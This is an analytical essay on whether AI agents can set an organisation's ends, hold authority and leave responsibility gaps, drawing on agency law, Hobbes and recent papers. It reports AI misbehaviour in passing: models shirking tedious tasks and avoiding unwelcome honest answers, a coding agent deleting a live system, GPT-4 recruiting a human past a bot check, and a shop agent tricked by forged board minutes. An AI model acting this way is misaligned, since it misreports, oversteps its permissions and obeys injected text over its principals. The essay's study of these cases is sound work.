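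But models favour some tasks over others when they can choose their own work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had picked. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Developers have no obvious reason to train for either habit, but Wang and colleagues could not trace where the habits came from because they lacked access to the models at earlier stages of training. An agent with these habits could put off tedious work, such as a stock count, and fail to report bad news.

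Asking a model about its preferences does not reliably reveal them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the final round of games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were often inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model would end up with.

If wanting means a disposition to choose some things over others, current models want some things, though unevenly. Hadfield and Koh still warn against treating them as ordinary buyers and sellers in economic analysis, because there is too little evidence about how they behave, and what there is may not hold for the next generation of models. Small differences from people could become large ones when many agents interact. If one shopper has an odd liking for a particular marketplace, prices barely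 change, but if millions of shopping agents share it, prices stop reflecting what people want. Nobody can be sure what an agent is trying to achieve, either. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that, after being trained to write insecure code, suggested that a user with marriage trouble hire an assassin.

They are more confident that designers could build agents without the human dislike of work. But the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues found suggests that this may take some effort.

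### Preferences that count for others

Even a perfectly consistent preference may give other people no reason to help satisfy it. A chess program reliably chooses moves that help it win, but nobody is obliged to let it win. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly argued in 1975 that a person who cares more about building a monument to a god than about eating properly still has a weaker claim to others' help with the monument than with food.

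One reason to respect a preference is that frustrating it can make its holder's life go worse. Wang and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. Their results give a manager a reason to check that the software finished a boring stock count, but not yet a reason to spare it the task for its own sake.

A preference can also count because of its holder's position. A shareholder's vote on a company's strategy counts however little the shareholder cares about the result. This way of counting matters more for setting an organisation's ends, and it doesn't obviously depend on having feelings. If an organisation's rules gave an AI system a vote, its choice would formally count in the same way within the organisation, though whether anyone should write such rules is a separate question.

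### A founder's instructions without the founder

Suppose a shipowner leaves £200 million for a permanent foundation to prevent blindness among the poor of a port city, and the law allows an AI system to run it alone. For forty years the system pays for cataract operations. Then the city grows rich, and its health service starts treating everyone's eyes for free. The system could keep to the founder's concern with blindness by paying for eye operations in a poorer country, or to the concern with the city by paying for hearing aids there. The founder left no instructions about which mattered more.

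During the first forty years, the foundation's end came from a human, but no living person had to share it. That is already possible in a foundation with human trustees, who may privately think the money should go to schools. Once the city is rich, the AI system has to fill in the rest of that end itself. It would only be interpreting the founder if the instructions pointed to an answer, and here they don't. If the system has to reinterpret them every few decades, a series of small, reasonable changes could lead it to spend the money on something that has little to do with cataracts.

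Human trustees would also be guessing. In England they could ask the charity regulator or a court to approve a new purpose close to the old one. They could also listen to the city's deaf residents and come to care about them, though an AI system might hear the same arguments and weigh them more carefully. No living person at the foundation would have the power to say that the founder's wishes no longer matter. People who think the dead already have too much control over money will find that troubling, but they should object equally to trustees who are bound to follow the founder's wishes to the letter.

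The case describes, without contradiction, a foundation whose ends come partly from a machine. This counts against the conceptual claim that an organisation's ends can only come from humans, but it leaves the moral claim open.

### The unexamined "high performer"

The foundation at least had a founder who chose its purpose. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a firm where it is hard to find anyone who did. The firm's hiring software learns from past records to predict whether each applicant will be a "high performer", then ranks the applicants. A recruiter reviews the ranking, can override it, and decides who advances, so the firm can name the person who approved each decision.

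But nobody asked what the firm should value in a new employee. Suppose the records define a high performer as someone whose manager gave them a top rating in each of their first three years. Anyone who took a year off to look after a sick parent would not count, and neither might someone whose main talent was making colleagues better at their jobs. The firm may or may not want to exclude such people, but it made that choice when it chose to predict "high performer", and it treated the choice as a technical setting.

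Walton concludes that a decision can be traced to a person who did not author its standards. The firm can connect the recruiter to the outcome, but authoring the standards would have required someone to face the choice of what to value, recognise it as a choice, and make it. A well-known test for human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour trace back to someone who understands it. Walton argues that this test misses the distinction, because the recruiter and her software could meet both conditions without anyone having decided what "high performer" ought to mean.

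People can author a standard by adopting one that others invented. Walton contrasts the hiring firm with a physician who uses AI to draft notes about a patient. The medical profession set the standards for such notes, and the physician adopted them by joining it. The firm bought software with a standard built in, and Walton does not count that as adopting the standard. That seems right for a firm that never examined it. If the managers had discussed the standard and decided that it suited the jobs they were filling, they would have adopted it in any ordinary sense, and Walton could agree. The paper has no data on how many firms examine the standards in the software they buy.

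Walton accepts that a standard can be sound even if nobody authored it, and that an authored one can still be bad. An applicant would surely rather face a fair standard that nobody chose than an unfair one that the directors had agonised over. But if somebody sets the standard, they can explain why the firm values this and not something else, and change it if the explanation turns out to be poor. Walton leaves open whether a more capable AI system could eventually do this, so the case is better evidence that somebody has to set the ends than that a human does.

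### The case for human ends

The strongest argument for having people set an organisation's ends starts from whom the organisation is for. An end is worth pursuing only if it matters to someone, and as far as anybody knows, things matter to people and not to machines. People are also entitled to choose their own ends, even when a wise guardian could choose for them. And they can choose, because they have wants that no machine gave them. If all this is true, an organisation that takes its ends from machines is no longer guided by what makes ends worth pursuing.

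A worthwhile aim may not have to matter to anyone. Some conservationists would say that a rare beetle is worth saving even if nobody will ever see or miss it. This objection does little to weaken the argument about hospitals and firms, because they exist to serve people.

The claim that nothing matters to machines may be false. Walton thinks current language models are poor candidates for having experiences, but finds no decisive argument against future ones having them. Even if things did matter to machines, it would not follow that machines should set ends. Newborn babies' interests count for a great deal in a hospital, but the babies have no say in its aims. This example is also a problem for the argument, because it shows that serving those to whom things matter is different from letting them decide. The argument therefore depends heavily on who is entitled to decide.

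That entitlement is strongest when people are running their own lives. A hospital's board usually sets its priorities on patients' behalf. An AI system that knew what ten thousand patients wanted might serve them better than nine directors who had met a few dozen. Current models would struggle to do this. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on turning a person's stated wishes about flights, apartments or hotels into numbers, such as what the person would pay. Every model's numbers were so inconsistent that no single set of values could have produced them. Cognitive abundance would presumably fix this, but it would not address a patient's objection that nobody asked them. That objection is strongest in public decisions, where people's values conflict.

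The idea that people have wants that did not come from a machine looks weakest when directors ask AI systems what to aim for. Walton cites experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The experiments tested advice in general, so they are only indirect evidence about people's aims. Walton also points out that companies already tailor what they publish so that AI systems will repeat it, and a pump manufacturer could do the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences. If every hospital board consults similar models, their aims could drift in the same direction without any board noticing.

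People's wants have always come partly from parents, advertisers and consultants, and we don't usually deny that these wants are their own. On Walton's account, an end becomes someone's own when they adopt it and can answer for it, wherever it came from. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which humans must adopt an organisation's ends but don't have to come up with them. How much protection this gives depends on how freely they adopt those ends. If the agent offers the board three ways to cut costs but leaves out asking the government for more money, the directors will make a real choice, but from a list they didn't write. They would be in a better position if they had written down what they wanted before seeing the list.

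## Authorising: where authority comes from and how it reaches a machine

The directors' written account of what they want doesn't by itself buy any pumps. The hospital owes the supplier £400,000 only if somebody's act counts as the hospital's own. The purchasing agent was clearly able to sign the contract, but whether it had permission depends on what the hospital told it. Whether its signature binds the hospital is a separate legal question, and the signature may be binding even if the hospital never gave permission.

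These differences are common. A burglar with a stolen key can open a door but has no permission to. A trainee buyer may have permission to haggle with suppliers but no power to commit the hospital to anything. If the chief executive privately forbids the head of purchasing to place orders above £50,000, an order for £400,000 can still bind the hospital, because the supplier has no way of knowing about the limit.

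### Actors and authors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Thomas Hobbes explained how one person's act can belong to another. He borrowed his terms from the theatre. The actor speaks and acts, and the author is whoever "owneth his words and actions". Authority is the right to do an act, and an actor gets it by commission from the person who holds that right. An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author as if the author had made it.

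An author may own an act without having foreseen it. For Hobbes, ownership depends on how much authority the author gave. If the members of a group authorise a representative "without stint", each of them owns everything the representative does, but if they set limits, none of them owns more than they commissioned. This makes sense, because an author who had to foresee every act would have little need for a representative.

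The hospital gave a limited instruction, but it's unclear whether "cut costs" covers buying a less reliable pump. Hobbes held that nobody is bound by an agreement made "against or beside the authority he gave", but offered no test for what falls beside it. He also held that anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so "at his own peril", so the supplier carries the risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone, which would leave the pump supplier with a contract against software that owns nothing.

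### The law of agency

Modern agency law has a test for what the commission covers that protects the supplier better. The standard summary of this law in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but is often followed by courts. Its main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

An agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it delivered 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never approved the most expensive option, but the assistant probably had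 authority to choose it, because the job was urgent and the boss had said nothing about price. If the boss had added "as cheaply as you can", the same choice would be much harder to defend.

For a human buyer told to cut costs, the answer would depend on the hospital's habits. If buyers there usually choose the make of equipment themselves, the buyer could reasonably assume they may choose the make of pumps too. If the hospital's engineers always approve pumps first, and the buyer knows it, the instruction to cut costs doesn't remove that step. An agent in doubt must sometimes ask. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

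An agent has apparent authority when the supplier reasonably believes it is authorised and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. But if the hospital listed the agent as its purchasing contact and paid its last twenty orders without complaint, the supplier has a good case. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the hospital withdraws the agent's permission on Monday, an order placed on Tuesday may still bind the hospital if the supplier hasn't heard. Desai and Riedl explain that without this protection, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

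Even if the agent had no authority of either kind, the hospital could adopt the contract afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it has the same effect as actual authority given from the start. A principal can ratify by saying so, or by acting in a way that only makes sense if it accepts the deal, such as using the pumps for six months. It must know the material facts and accept the whole deal, so the hospital couldn't keep the low price and drop the three-year term.

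All this applies easily to a human buyer, but the Restatement's definition of an agent excludes software. Principals and agents must both be persons, meaning individuals, organisations or other entities that can hold rights and duties. Powell recounts in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020) that, according to the official commentary, a computer program can be neither, and programs are "at present" "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell argues that the commentary's drafters had in mind programs that mechanically follow instructions, and that agency law should recognise systems able to cope with the unexpected as persons. Desai and Riedl disagree, because an agency relationship needs consent on both sides and software cannot consent.

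If the purchasing agent is only a tool, using it is the hospital's own act, like signing with a pen. Oddly, the hospital may then have fewer excuses than it would with a human buyer, because it can't claim that a tool exceeded its authority. By denying that software is an agent, the law may make its owner answer for more of what it does. Courts could soften this by applying the rules of agency by analogy, or through the law of mistake.

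### Contracts that no one reads

In nearly every US state, two programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. This rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The drafters called such programs "electronic agents", although they thought of them as tools. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of the term accordingly.

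Under Section 14, the pump contract isn't invalid just because nobody at the hospital read it, but the section doesn't establish whose contract it is. The federal E-Sign Act makes the same distinction more explicitly. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), covers both points in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The General Assembly recommended it to all states, without a vote, in the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). A model law has no force until a state enacts it. If the hospital's country had done so, a court would work through the pump contract roughly as follows:

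1. The lack of human review doesn't by itself make the contract invalid (article 5).
2. If the hospital and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated order is, the court follows it. Otherwise the order belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, which is the hospital (article 7).
3. The hospital can't escape merely because the result was unexpected (also article 7).
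4. The supplier may not rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hospital didn't expect it (article 8).

The hospital would probably lose at the fourth step. Nobody there thought about this make of pump, but it was foreseeable that an agent told to cut costs might buy a cheaper one. It would be different if the agent had ordered 4,000 pumps for a hospital with 200 beds. The hospital could hardly have expected that, and a supplier who knew the hospital's size should have realised this. A supplier who didn't know its size might still be able to enforce the order. The model law is therefore more specific than Hobbes about when an author owns an unforeseen act. The author is bound unless they could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party should have realised that.

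This is harder to apply when the other side is also a machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led a trader's software to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority examined what the programmer knew, reasoning that the software only did what the programmer had designed it to do. This doesn't carry over well to two language models negotiating a sale of pumps, because the supplier's model might detect that the hospital's agent has misread a quantity and exploit the error without anyone at the supplier knowing. The test in Article 8 is what the supplier "could reasonably be expected to have known", and it isn't settled whether this includes what the supplier's software had detected.

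The parties can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on their own rules beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May 2026. UNCITRAL notes that companies were mostly using automated contracting for routine, low-risk deals, or on platforms whose rules both sides had already accepted. But the model law does not exclude contracts that are neither routine nor low-risk, such as a three-year contract for equipment that keeps patients alive.

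### Powers that have to stay where they are

Ordinary purchasing therefore doesn't need a human signature. Some other acts, such as voting, must be done by a particular person or body. Under the Restatement, if an act can't be delegated, it doesn't count as the principal's act when an agent does it.

Company law reserves some powers for boards. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every director must be a human being. A British company needs at least one human director. A board can leave routine choices, such as which pumps to buy, to staff or software. But a Delaware board can't let even a committee of its own members change the company's by-laws, or recommend a merger that needs the shareholders' approval. Directors may take advice from an AI system on such matters. British directors must exercise independent judgement, and a board that had resolved always to follow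 the advice would have trouble showing that it did so. However, nothing stops directors from considering the advice each time and always agreeing with it.

During the Second World War, British officials requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona, which complained that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1943 that an official's decision counts as the minister's own, because ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally. The law treats the official and the minister as one, so this isn't strictly delegation. The court justified the arrangement by pointing out that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do.

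The Carltona principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order to detain the Irish republican Gerry Adams was invalid, because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally and a junior minister had done so instead. The principle may not cover software, since it grew out of the relationship between ministers and their officials. For social security, Parliament addressed this in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it.

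Where no such law exists, a machine's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter from the tax office saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle a debt, interest included. An official had entered some details into a system that produced the letter from a template. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest, saying that it had never decided to waive that interest. The Full Federal Court agreed by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no official had gone through that process. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to adapt to automation, and that it was unfair for a government to disown a letter that looked like a decision.

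*Pintarich* supports keeping humans in charge less strongly than it appears to. The template letter was a mistake, not the output of a system the tax office had set up to decide on interest, so the court didn't have to rule on a machine that was meant to decide. Requiring a human mind also protected the tax office at the taxpayer's expense. A supplier who sent a customer the same letter would have had more trouble taking it back, since contract law mostly depends on what a reasonable reader would understand. If the hospital could use *Pintarich* against its supplier, it could let the agent sign everything and then claim it had never decided to enter the contracts it regretted.

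### Giving an agent its authority

Courts apply these rules after something has gone wrong. An organisation that uses agents needs controls that work before an order goes out, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software. Desai and Riedl argue that technical controls can restrain software better than the law restrains people. An agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts its request, which usually arrives through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel for requests between programs. The seller's system can reject any request that breaks the rules.

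The purchasing agent first needs an identity of its own that suppliers can trace to the hospital. If it uses an employee's login, the records will show that the employee bought the pumps. The usual proof of identity is a digital key, but that shows only that whoever is using the key has it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with stronger checks. The agent first confirms its owner's identity biometrically. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, publicly links the owner to the agent. The agent then produces a mathematical proof that the program now running is the one its owner registered, without revealing the code. A supplier could then be fairly sure that nobody had swapped the hospital's agent for another program. But the registered program can still choose the wrong pumps, and a biometric check suits one person with one agent better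 than a hospital with hundreds of staff.

The next step is to state what the agent may do. Lin and colleagues use signed digital credentials that another program can check. The hospital's credential might allow the agent to buy medical equipment from approved suppliers, for up to £50,000 an order, until Friday at 6 p.m. Because the credential expires, a forgotten agent doesn't keep its powers for years. The pump order would fail the check on price, but the agent could split it into eight orders of £50,000, so the credential also needs a limit on total spending. It's much harder to express "reliable enough for our patients" as a limit.

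A credential that the supplier has to check also makes the agent's legal power match its permission more closely. The private £50,000 limit on the head of purchasing didn't protect the hospital because the supplier couldn't know about it. If the supplier's system has just read a £50,000 limit in the agent's credential, the supplier can hardly claim it reasonably believed that the agent could spend £400,000.

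Purchasing agents may also give work to other agents. Under the Restatement, an agent can appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Kolt explains that, in practice, the agent must reasonably believe that the principal consents, or be unable to reach the principal in an emergency. Software can enforce a similar rule with a chain of credentials, where each credential is signed by the holder of the one above it and grants no more authority than that one. The hospital lets the purchasing agent spend up to £50,000, and the purchasing agent lets a negotiating agent spend up to £20,000 on pumps. If the negotiating agent signs a £30,000 order, the supplier's system can check the chain and reject it, even though the purchasing agent could have placed the same order.

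Such a chain preserves spending limits but may lose the purpose of the instruction. "Cut costs, but nothing the nurses will hate" may reach the third agent as "find the cheapest". Kolt also asks whether AI agents should be able to appoint human subagents. This is no longer far-fetched. In a test before GPT-4's release, researchers used the model to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. A worker in such a chain takes orders from software whose authority comes from people the worker may never hear of.

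Finally, the hospital must be able to take the authority back. Revoking a human agent's authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The hospital can cancel a software agent's credential, but orders may already be waiting in a queue, and subagents may still hold their own credentials. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, which creates version 42, and the gateway rejects the old order instead of sending it.

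For the hospital, the new evidence could be a safety warning about the pumps that arrives ten minutes after the agent's order is approved and five minutes before it goes out. The agent is unchanged and still has its credential, but the reasons for trusting it with this purchase no longer hold. Shajari would let the agent's authority shrink, and later grow back, within a ceiling set by the principal. The tests used only a simulated trading system, and somebody must specify in advance which kinds of evidence matter, a list that would probably not include a warning in a nurses' online forum.

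### Whose instructions count

Credentials control what an agent can do to the outside world. The language model inside the agent receives text from many sources and still needs a way to determine whose instructions to follow. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents break the two-party relationship on which agency law depends, because the user and the companies that train, host and build on a model all shape its behaviour. Two of the biggest developers have published rankings of whose instructions should take priority.

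Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build services on Claude, and the users. They generally get trust in that order, though not strictly. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful gets less trust. OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec relies more on fixed levels. Root rules, which only OpenAI can change, are at the top. System rules, also from OpenAI, come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default guidelines that developers and users can override. If two instructions conflict, the one at the higher level takes precedence.

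The two documents treat most other text alike. If a supplier's web page contains the sentence "The hospital's board has approved a £400,000 order," the model should treat this as information about the page, not as an instruction or an approval. OpenAI's version lets someone with authority give that authority to such a source, for instance by telling the model to follow the instructions in a particular file. Both documents also limit how authority passes between AI agents. If an agent that can't approve a purchase itself passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and the power to approve can't grow as it passes from one agent to the next. OpenAI's models should give subagents only a defined part of their own task, within what the user agreed to.

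Models don't always follow these rules. The journalists who talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away its stock did so partly with forged minutes of a board meeting, which a human shopkeeper might have checked by phoning a board member.

The rankings also mean that the hospital, though legally the principal, is not the highest-ranked authority for its own agent. Hospitals already employ pharmacists who will refuse some instructions because of their professional duties. But those duties come from legislation and a public regulator, while a private company writes the top-level rules for its model. Even so, Anthropic's constitution presents Anthropic's authority as coming from outside the company. It gives Anthropic the final say on safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and expressly not because of any special wisdom.

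### Whether authority has to start with a human

The negotiating agent got its authority from the purchasing agent, which got it from the hospital. A chain like this must start with someone who had authority without receiving it. If machines have only the authority that people give them, a human has to come first, and Daley's claim about authorising would be true by definition, however capable machines became.

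The regress has to end somewhere, but not necessarily with a human. The purchasing agent's principal is the hospital, not its chief executive, who is also the hospital's agent. Hobbes used the same example. He thought a hospital could have a representative but could never be an author, because it is inanimate, so its overseer's authority had to come from its owners or governors, under a state. Modern law now treats incorporated hospitals as principals in their own right. Under the American Law Institute's rules, whether an organisation can be a principal depends on the law that applies to it, and no human needs to own the act on its behalf.

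The people who founded the hospital and passed the laws that made it a legal person didn't authorise the pump contract, and many of them may be dead. Going further back doesn't lead to a first human authoriser either. Nobody gave the British Parliament its authority to legislate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a legal system rests on a shared practice in which officials treat certain sources as law. Authority does then depend on humans, but through acceptance by many people over a long time, and none of them authorises anything by taking part.

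If acceptance is enough to create authority, a machine could have it too. Suppose a legislature gave an AI system the power to approve purchases for a foundation like the shipowner's, with no human trustee above it, and courts enforced the contracts. The system's approvals would bind the foundation just as a board's do. Hobbes described a similar arrangement in ancient temples, where pagan gods held property through state-appointed officials. An idol, Hobbes wrote, "is nothing", so the authority came from the state. The AI system's authority would also come from the state, but the system, unlike an idol, could make the choices itself.

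If a machine that gets its powers from the law is a mere actor, with the legislature as the author, then a hospital is a mere actor too, because its powers also come from the law. Organisations would then authorise nothing, which contradicts the premise of Daley's argument. Anyone who accepts that a company can authorise a contract has accepted that the law can create an authoriser, and needs a further reason to hold that it could never create one out of software.

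Hobbes's account suggests a possible reason, which is that an author owns the consequences of an act as well as the act itself. The hospital can lose £400,000 on a bad contract, and its directors can lose their jobs. An AI system with no money and no career could sign for the foundation but would have nothing at stake in the contract.

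## Being held responsible, and whether AI agents leave no one to blame

The agent that bought the pumps has nothing to lose, so the injured patient will look for a person who does. Nobody knew that the agent was buying these pumps, so everyone the patient might blame has an excuse. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems fitting but no one meets the conditions for it. Whether the purchase leaves such a gap depends partly on what the patient means by "responsible".

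### Five meanings of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a ship's captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The captain insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the deaths and the lost property. "Responsible" has several meanings in this story, and five meanings matter for AI agents.

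| Meaning | What it involves | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Being part of what brought it about | The agent's choice and the faulty pump |
| Holding a role | Having a duty to look after something | The head of purchasing, who must see that equipment is fit for use |
| Being answerable | Owing others an explanation and being open to their judgement | The hospital, when the patient asks why it bought these pumps |
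| Being blameworthy | Having done wrong without a good excuse | Nobody, if all the excuses hold |
| Being liable | Having a legal duty to pay for or repair the harm | Probably the hospital |

A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but isn't to blame for them, though she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

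Being answerable is easy to confuse with being blameworthy. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1996 that an act can express what someone values without making that person a fair target for sanctions. David Shoemaker later distinguished answerability as a third kind of responsibility. A surgeon whose patient dies on the operating table owes the family an account of what happened, even if that account shows that the surgeon did nothing wrong.

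For public bodies, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, even a perfect log of the agent's reasons doesn't make anyone accountable for the pumps. Someone has to take the log to a coroner or a regulator, answer questions about it, and risk consequences if the answers are bad.

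### What holding someone responsible achieves

When people hold someone responsible for a harm, they usually want several of the following:

- Explanation: the patient finds out what happened and why the hospital thought the risk was acceptable.
- Compensation: someone pays for the patient's treatment and lost wages.
- Deterrence: people who expect to answer for a purchase take more care over it.
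- Correction: the hospital finds out what went wrong and changes it.
- Recognition of the wrong: someone who can speak for the hospital accepts that it owed the patient better.

Three of these don't need a blameworthy person. An insurer can compensate the patient, an investigator can explain the failure, and an engineer can take the remaining pumps out of use.

Deterrence works only on someone who cares about the consequences. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a human scientist with an AI agent, each of whom could loosen a safety check to get a failed computer simulation to finish. The scientist knows that this may damage their career, which deters them before they act. An agent has no career, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, the consequences fall on the people around it. DeBardeleben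 concludes that the organisation's liability has to take effect beforehand, through limits on what the agent can do, which means that deterrence has to work on whoever gives the agent its powers.

Recognition is the hardest to provide when nobody did anything wrong. The chief executive can say the hospital is sorry that the pump failed, but that is closer to condolence than to apology.

### The argument for a gap

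Here is the usual argument that AI agents leave no one to blame:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what led to it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of an AI system that learns or decides for itself may have had too little of both.
3. The system itself can't be to blame.
4. There is no one else to blame.

Therefore nobody is to blame for some of the harms such systems cause. People who worry about this also assume it is bad, which is a separate claim.

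Premise 1 is an old principle. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of blame in three countries, gives the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen it, she isn't to blame for the damage.

The case for premise 2 comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which gave the problem its name. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described and somebody gets hurt, the operator is responsible, and if it behaves differently, the manufacturer is. This way of assigning responsibility fails for a machine that learns while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. By then the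 lift has changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because the lift learns by trying things out.

A person also can't always supervise the machine. Matthias discussed a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

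Today's purchasing agent may not learn on the job the way the lift does, but premise 2 doesn't depend on learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a system can also be hard to predict because it is opaque or because many people and programs interact in it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the most influential case for premises 3 and 4. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow rules out three candidates for blame:

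- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. In any case, blaming them for the choices of an autonomous system would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
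- The aircraft can't suffer in a way that would make anything done to it count as punishment. (Whether a machine could be blamed after all is a separate debate.)

Sparrow also thinks the gap would be bad because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be responsible for the decision to kill them, and their relatives are entitled to know who that was and what the reasons were. Sparrow therefore thinks it would be wrong to use such weapons.

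Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but often neither they nor their makers will deserve punishment for it. This creates a retribution gap, in which many people want somebody punished but no one deserves it. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are easier to fill, for example with an insurance fund. Money may not satisfy people who want a culprit, though. After the 2008 financial crisis, there were loud calls to punish individual bankers as well as fining the banks.

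Danaher concedes that someone who believes in punishing exactly those who deserve it should see no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The danger is that frustrated people might pick a scapegoat, lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves, or blame the machine. In one experiment Danaher describes, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous, but less when it explained what it was doing. An explanation doesn't obviously change how much blame anyone deserves, so a manufacturer could exploit these tendencies to draw blame away from itself.

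### The decision to let the agent choose

The most direct reply attacks premise 2. Nobody at the hospital chose this make of pump, but somebody chose to let software choose it.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 purchases a year, and tests have shown that each has a one in a thousand chance of being unsafe. The manager can foresee a 63% chance of at least one unsafe purchase within the year, though not which purchase it will be. Some philosophers make the same point about Sparrow's officer, who controls the risk by deciding whether the aircraft flies, even without controlling which target it bombs.

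Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it, because statistics about how well lifts perform in general can't rule out a particular mistake. That seems to demand too much foresight. A drunk driver can't foresee which pedestrian the car will hit, but we don't accept that as an excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* sets out a version of premise 1 in which a person can be responsible for what an AI system does only if people can sufficiently control and predict it. By that standard, someone who let a tiger loose in a playground would be blameless, since nobody can control a tiger. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whom nobody fully controls and who are too young to blame. But most people blame the commanders who send children into battle, both for recruiting them and for the killings.

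Recent accidents with AI agents mostly fit this reply. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe how Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their costs. The agent decided to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China in December 2025. They report that an engineer's permissions were too broad and that Amazon's rule requiring two people's approval did not cover agents. Somebody could have changed either of these beforehand, so their claim that no human could have prevented the failure may be true only of the minutes in which the agent was deleting things. Elsewhere they argue, more convincingly, that talk of a system's "autonomous behavior" hides decisions about matters such as permissions and approval rules.

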